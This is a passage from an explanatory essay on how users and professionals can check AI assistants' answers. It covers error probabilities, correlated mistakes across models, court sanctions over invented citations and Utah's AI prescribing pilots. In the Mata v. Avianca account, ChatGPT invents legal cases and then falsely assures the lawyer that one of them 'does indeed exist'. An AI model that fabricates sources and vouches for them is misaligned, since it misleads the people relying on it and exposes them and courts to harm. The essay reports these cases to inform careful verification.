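About four such answers in ten contain a mistake, even though the average claim is 95% likely to be right. If Ruth checks the threshold and the deadline and corrects any error, the chance that the whole answer is right rises to 92%. If she checked all eight general points instead, she would do four times as much work and raise the chance to only 64%.

These figures assume that she can tell which claims are weak. If she recognises each weak claim only 70% of the time, and otherwise accepts it unchecked, the whole answer has about an 82% chance of being right. A good way to spot weak claims is to look for those that depend on a place, the current year or her own circumstances. She could also ask the assistant which claims it is least sure of, but the claims it leaves out may still be wrong.

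### What makes something a check

Ruth might follow the steps of checking without any chance of finding a mistake. On Melchior's account, a person has checked that a claim is true if she deliberately used a method to find out whether it was true, the method was suitable, and it correctly indicated that the claim was true. The main requirement for suitability is sensitivity, which Ruth's method would lack. A sensitive method would not indicate that the claim was true if the claim were false.

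Looking up the date of a treaty in an encyclopedia usually counts as a check, because if the countries had signed it a year later, the encyclopedia would very probably give the later year. Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" doesn't count if it would say yes even when its answer was wrong. Melchior calls such a method "monotonous", because it gives the same result whether or not the claim is true. Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge against its own readings had the same fault.

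A method can also be sensitive to one mistake and not another. Melchior distinguishes checking that Peter, and not somebody else, cleaned the kitchen today from checking that he cleaned it today and not on another day. A page headed "31 January: tax deadline" may rule out that Ruth has the wrong month, but she can't tell from it whether that is the date for filing her return or for paying the tax.

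Independence matters because two methods with the same weakness will miss the same mistakes. Woodard gives an example from biology in which researchers saw dense bodies in blood platelets with a light microscope, then looked for them with an electron microscope. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so a fault that produced a false image in one was unlikely to produce it in the other. Looking through the light microscope again would have guarded against a careless observation, but not against a flaw in the instrument. Friedman similarly notes that repeating the same test soon becomes pointless.

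### Asking the same assistant, or another one

Asking an assistant the same question again can expose a guess, because guesses tend to vary. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used this to detect invented answers, by measuring how much the meaning of a model's answers changes over several attempts. On average, their method scored a randomly chosen right answer as more dependable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But it can't detect the many errors that a model repeats every time. Ruth should at least start a new conversation, so that the assistant's earlier answer doesn't influence the new one.

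Even a second model from another company may repeat the first one's mistake, because companies train their models on much of the same text, and assistants that search the web may read the same page. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a task of screening job applicants. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

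Some of this similarity may come from faulty tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the test will mark them all wrong. People and models are also more likely to choose some wrong options than others. But models share real mistakes too. For example, most of them failed the spatial question in Kelly and colleagues' exam.

Suppose two assistants are each wrong on 10% of questions with four options. If their errors were independent and they chose at random among the wrong options, an answer they agreed on would be right 99.6% of the time. Now suppose the second assistant is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on is then right about 96.6% of the time. That is still better than 90%, but matching answers are wrong about eight times as often as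 they would be if the errors were independent. In the decision rule, *d*, the share of the first assistant's errors that the comparison catches, falls from about 97% to 70%.

A second assistant is therefore most useful when it disagrees with the first. Ruth then learns within a few seconds that at least one answer is wrong or that her question was unclear. If the two agree about her medicines, she should still phone the pharmacist. With the table's other figures unchanged, the call would be worth £18 even if the remaining error rate were one in a thousand.

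### Cited pages, code and proofs

Opening the page an assistant cites is often the best check for the effort. Ruth needs to see whether the page supports the answer and whether its writer was in a position to know. An accountant's blog can't settle a question about tax deadlines the way the tax office's own page can. The assistant may have done most of the work by finding the page, and if it also quotes the exact sentence, she can find that within seconds. But opening the page only exposes errors the assistant made in reading it. If the page itself is wrong, she needs another source that didn't copy from the first.

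Ruth also needs to check that the page is current. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an assistant helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. The assistant checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still there, but it applies to the old draft and doesn't justify sending the new one. Ruth's checks can go out of date in the same way. If her doctor changes her dose, last month's call to the pharmacist no longer covers her medicines.

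Users can check a computer program by running it. Suppose an assistant writes a spreadsheet formula for the sales tax that Ruth owes. She can try it on three months for which her accountant has already worked out the tax. If it gets any of them wrong, the formula probably has a mistake. If it gets all three right, it may still fail on a month with refunds, so she should include one. Tests that the assistant writes itself are less independent, because it may misunderstand the tax the same way in both the tests and the formula. If the assistant merely says that it has run the tests, Ruth is still relying on its testimony.

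A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. If the checker works properly, it doesn't matter whether a famous mathematician or an unreliable assistant wrote the proof. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Alglave and Cousot make a related point about their own framework, which they tested with Lean and other tools. Given a set of rules about passports, their checks can establish what follows from the rules, but not whether the passport office really uses them.

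Proofs are an extreme case of answers that are much easier to check than to produce. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check 83 × 97 in a minute. A completed sudoku is similar, and so is the claim that a 60-page lease allows subletting, as long as the assistant says which clause allows it. Ruth can make many answers easier to check by asking the assistant to point to what supports them. This works less well for the claim that nothing in the lease forbids subletting, because no single sentence can confirm it, and she would have to read the whole lease or at least search it carefully.

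### When the user can't check the answer herself

A user may have the evidence in front of her and still be unable to judge it. In *Why a careless use of AI tools may contribute to an epistemological crisis*, Strasser argues that people need expertise to verify what AI tools produce, and that beginners don't have it yet. Strasser cites a newspaper report that mushroom guides sold on Amazon, apparently written with AI, described poisonous mushrooms as edible. Readers who need such a guide probably couldn't spot the mistake. Strasser also worries that machine-written text is spreading across the web, where readers often can't recognise it. A user who looks for a second source may then find another AI-generated answer and mistake it for independent confirmation.

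Strasser accepts that people can use translation software to get the gist of a text, but thinks they should consult someone who knows the language before signing an important contract. Ruth can likewise ask a pharmacist about her medicines. She can judge whether he is qualified and whether she has told him her doses, even though she can't judge the pharmacology. Believing him still means relying on testimony, but it counts as a check if his errors don't depend on the assistant's. Professional rules may give her a further reason to rely on him. If nobody suitable is available, she can wait to take the supermarket medicine until somebody is.

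Calling the pharmacist protects her only if he relies on his own training or a reference work that people have checked. If he types her question into the same assistant and reads out the reply, she will hear the same answer from someone she finds more reassuring, and may not think to ask where he got it.

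## How much checking do courts and clinics require?

Ruth can decide whether to check an answer. Lawyers and doctors have less freedom, because courts and regulators have begun to set rules on how far they may rely on AI. Courts expect a lawyer to look up the cases an assistant cites, however good the assistant is. In Utah, by contrast, an AI system may prescribe acne medicine with less and less supervision as it treats more patients.

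### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. When he asked for cases that supported Mata's side, ChatGPT made them up.

Schwartz, the lawyer in Magnus's example, asked ChatGPT about one of the cases, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". His first affidavit gave the impression that this assurance had misled him. But the judge noted in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) that Schwartz later said he had asked only after he had filed the cases and begun to suspect that Varghese was invented. He had also checked for himself by searching for the full decision, but when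 he couldn't find it, he ignored the result and kept quiet.

A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz's work because they had been colleagues for more than 25 years. But Schwartz had built that track record only in state courts, and the question concerned an international treaty and federal bankruptcy law.

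Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He applied Rule 11 of the federal court rules, under which anyone who files a document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims have a proper basis. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

### Ayinde

The High Court of England and Wales set out a stricter duty in June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025). Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports or the National Archives' free database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. They have the same duty when they rely on research that someone else did with AI.

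In one case, a junior barrister called Sarah Forey cited five non-existent decisions on behalf of a homeless man. She denied using AI. She also argued that the legal principles were sound, and her side compared the citations to the wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. The judges replied that this "entirely misses the point". She had also misstated the law, writing that the council had to house her client when the statute only gave it the power to. Even if every principle had been correct, a judge who accepted one because of an invented case would have been right only by luck.

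In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. He had researched the law himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor used the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One was attributed to the judge handling the application. Sharp called it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

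A tax tribunal had earlier suggested that people could reduce the danger by telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure, and by asking it about the weaknesses in their case. Sharp did not think this would materially reduce the risk. That now looks a little harsh, since some newer models decline most of the questions they would get wrong. But people who give the assistant these instructions still need to look up the cases it cites.

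The judgment gives two grounds for the duty. First, Sharp thought that free tools such as ChatGPT could not do reliable legal research, a claim that can go out of date as the evidence changes. A few months later, AI products outscored lawyers in the Vals AI comparison. Second, she compared AI research to the work of a trainee, for which a lawyer is equally responsible, however good the trainee is.

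This duty would still be needed even if the assistant were very accurate. If one citation in a thousand is invented and a document contains 30, there is about a 3% chance that at least one is invented. A firm that filed 200 such documents a year without checking them could expect about six to contain an invented case.

### Sanctions in late 2026

The best-known count of these cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French researcher Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell during the year from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter.

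Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the fall. Lawyers may also be checking more, and some recent decisions may not have reached him yet. Part of the fall could also be due to errors becoming subtler, such as citations of real cases that don't support the argument. The database can't show how often AI research is wrong, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without error or contained AI errors that no one noticed.

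Penalties vary widely. In October 2026, Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the database, 116 of which recorded a professional sanction. Where an entry gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000. In June a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they first corrected their filing. In a New York case described in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

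English courts have continued to find such cases since Ayinde. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In October, the barrister Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases across the United Kingdom.

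American courts disagree about whether they need new rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring a certificate about AI but decided against it. Existing rules made lawyers responsible for what they filed, so a certificate would mainly have reminded them of that.

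### Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association takes a more flexible approach. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, states that the appropriate amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the [generative AI] tool and the specific task". The opinion interprets the association's model rules of conduct for lawyers and does not bind the courts.

Earlier testing can reduce the checking a lawyer has to do. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if she has already read a smaller set herself and found the tool's summaries of them accurate. The opinion adds that a tool designed for legal practice, or for a limited task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it. Before she submits anything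 to a court, however, she must still review the AI's output, including the citations, and correct any errors.

Vaquill AI points out that the opinion gives no number for how much checking is enough. Suppose the lawyer has summaries of 500 contracts and checks 20 at random. If all 20 are accurate, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 70 of the 500 are wrong. If she checks 59 and finds no mistakes, the limit falls to about 24. That might be good enough for a rough overview of the contracts, but not if her client were buying a company and a single overlooked clause could stop the sale.

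An article in the National Law Review calls the guidance inconsistent because the opinion describes AI tools as "a rapidly moving target", yet lets lawyers check less based on their experience with a tool that may since have changed. This is a good objection to relying on last year's experience, but it has much less force against the contracts example, because the lawyer can test the tool on some contracts from a batch on the same day she uses it for the ones she leaves unread.

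The allowance for tools designed for lawyers is harder to defend. Magesh and colleagues found that such tools hallucinated on at least 17% of the test questions. In a 2026 appeal described by Vaquill AI, a lawyer had used a research assistant from an established legal publisher, and the court warned that even tools from trusted companies carry this risk. A tool's intended use is some reason to expect accuracy, but good results in a test of the task in question are a much better reason.

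### The Utah prescribing pilot

Utah's rules for AI prescriptions come closer to putting a number on how much checking is required. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

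The formula for a clean record shows how much evidence these stages could provide. The table also includes a record of 250 for comparison with another Utah pilot. The last column gives the chance that a mistake affecting one patient in a thousand would not have appeared.

| Decisions reviewed, with no mistakes | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a one-in-1,000 mistake |
|---|---|---|
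| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |

No errors in the first 100 cases would be reasonable evidence that the system usually prescribes sensibly. But if its true error rate were just under 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a physician saw it. The state presumably accepts this risk because most mistakes with acne creams do little harm and a doctor can soon correct them.

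Even if reviewers found no errors in 500 decisions, they would learn little about rare harms. If one patient in a thousand had a severe reaction that the system should have foreseen, the reviewers would probably see no cases, but there would be about 100 among 100,000 patients. A reviewer who looks only at the prescription may also miss harm that appears weeks later.

The record would be even weaker evidence for unusual patients. Suppose 2% of patients are pregnant, which rules out some acne treatments. Only about ten of the first 500 patients would be pregnant, and ten decisions with no mistakes found are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% among pregnant patients. All the upper limits on the error rate would double if the physician noticed only half of the mistakes.

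The weekly sample mainly helps reveal that the system has become worse. Unlike the earlier reviews, it can't protect most of the patients whose prescriptions are wrong that week. Suppose the physician checks 20 decisions a week. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, she would have a 64% chance of seeing a mistake in the first week. At 1%, the chance would be 18%, and she would need about 15 weeks to be 95% sure of seeing one.

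### A separate record for each kind of drug

Utah uses a different rule for Doctronic, a company whose AI has renewed prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure since January 2026. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10% of renewals.

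Counting each class separately is an improvement, because otherwise a poor record with diabetes drugs could go unnoticed behind a good one with blood pressure tablets. It is also a lot of work, since ten classes would require 2,500 reviews. Nolla's rule counts all patients together, whichever treatment they receive. If its system divided the first 500 patients evenly among five treatments, a clean record would support a limit of only about 3% for each treatment.

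Utah's medical licensing board thought the Doctronic rule was too weak. In an April 2026 letter, it urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges. The state replied that the system has to pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. Hooper Lundy also reports that none of the known incidents posed more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. That is encouraging about common mistakes, but a few months without a serious incident is weak evidence about rare ones.

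### Duties that come with a role

These rules could be about what a professional is justified in believing, or about what she owes to her clients, her patients and the court. The Ayinde case suggests that the role matters a great deal. The council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases Forey had cited. His letters reached the solicitor supervising the case and that solicitor's paralegal, who both wrongly assumed that the citations contained only small errors. The judges found the paralegal blameless, because she had referred everything to her supervisor or the barrister, but they reported the supervisor to his regulator. The two had much the same evidence for the same false belief, so a difference in justification can hardly explain why only one of them failed in a duty.

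The role also explains why a lawyer must check for the court's benefit. Sharp quoted another judge's remark that courts must be able "to rely without question" on the lawyers who appear before them. This reliance resembles the unquestioning trust Nguyen describes. A judge can reasonably assume that a cited case exists if lawyers routinely check, and hearings would take far longer if she couldn't.

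But the role alone doesn't explain why the required checking changes. Nolla's 600th patient is owed as much care as the sixth. By the 600th, though, physicians have reviewed 500 decisions, and if they found few mistakes, they have much better evidence that the next one will be right. The most plausible reading is that the role determines who must make sure a decision is right and how small the risk of error has to be, while the evidence determines how much checking is needed to meet that standard. Formal Opinion 512 also fits this reading, because the lawyer in its example owes her client the same competence whether or not she has tested the tool.

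The duty to look up every citation seems not to fit the idea that a good record can make checking unnecessary, since the duty applies however good the record is. The reason may be mostly that a search costs little compared with an invented case. If a lawyer's time is worth £200 an hour, a two-minute search costs about £7. If an invented case would cost everyone involved a total of £5,000, the search is worthwhile unless the chance that the case is invented is below about one in 700. An assistant may well become that accurate, and courts that still insisted on the search would then have to defend it as something a lawyer owes the court regardless of the risk.

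### What carries over to ordinary users

Some of these duties already apply to people with no professional role. Rule 11 covers anyone who files a document without a lawyer, and most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In one British case that Sharp describes, a Mrs Harber appealed against a tax penalty and gave the tribunal nine decisions that supported her. She said a friend in a solicitor's office had provided them. All nine were invented, and she had not known about the free websites where she could have looked them up.

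If Ruth appealed against a penalty for missing her tax deadline, she would be in the same position. She may believe the assistant's account of the law for her own purposes on whatever evidence she has. But once she cites a case to a tribunal, she asks other people to rely on it, and they will spend time looking for it if it doesn't exist. A tribunal might reasonably expect less legal skill from her than from a solicitor, but she can still search for the case by name.

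When Ruth asks about something that concerns only herself, no client could complain if she didn't check, but she still has a practical reason to check the answer about her medicines. She can't collect evidence as Utah does, because she asks too few such questions and has no physician to review the answers.

A patient could benefit from other people's reviews, as Nolla's later patients do, but she should find out what those reviews covered. The state's permission is not by itself evidence of accuracy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) expressly states that it does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI. A patient has better grounds for trust if physicians have reviewed many decisions about people like her and found them correct. If she is pregnant or takes several other medicines, the reviews may have included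 very few people like her, so she has good reason to ask for a physician even if the system doesn't refer her to one.
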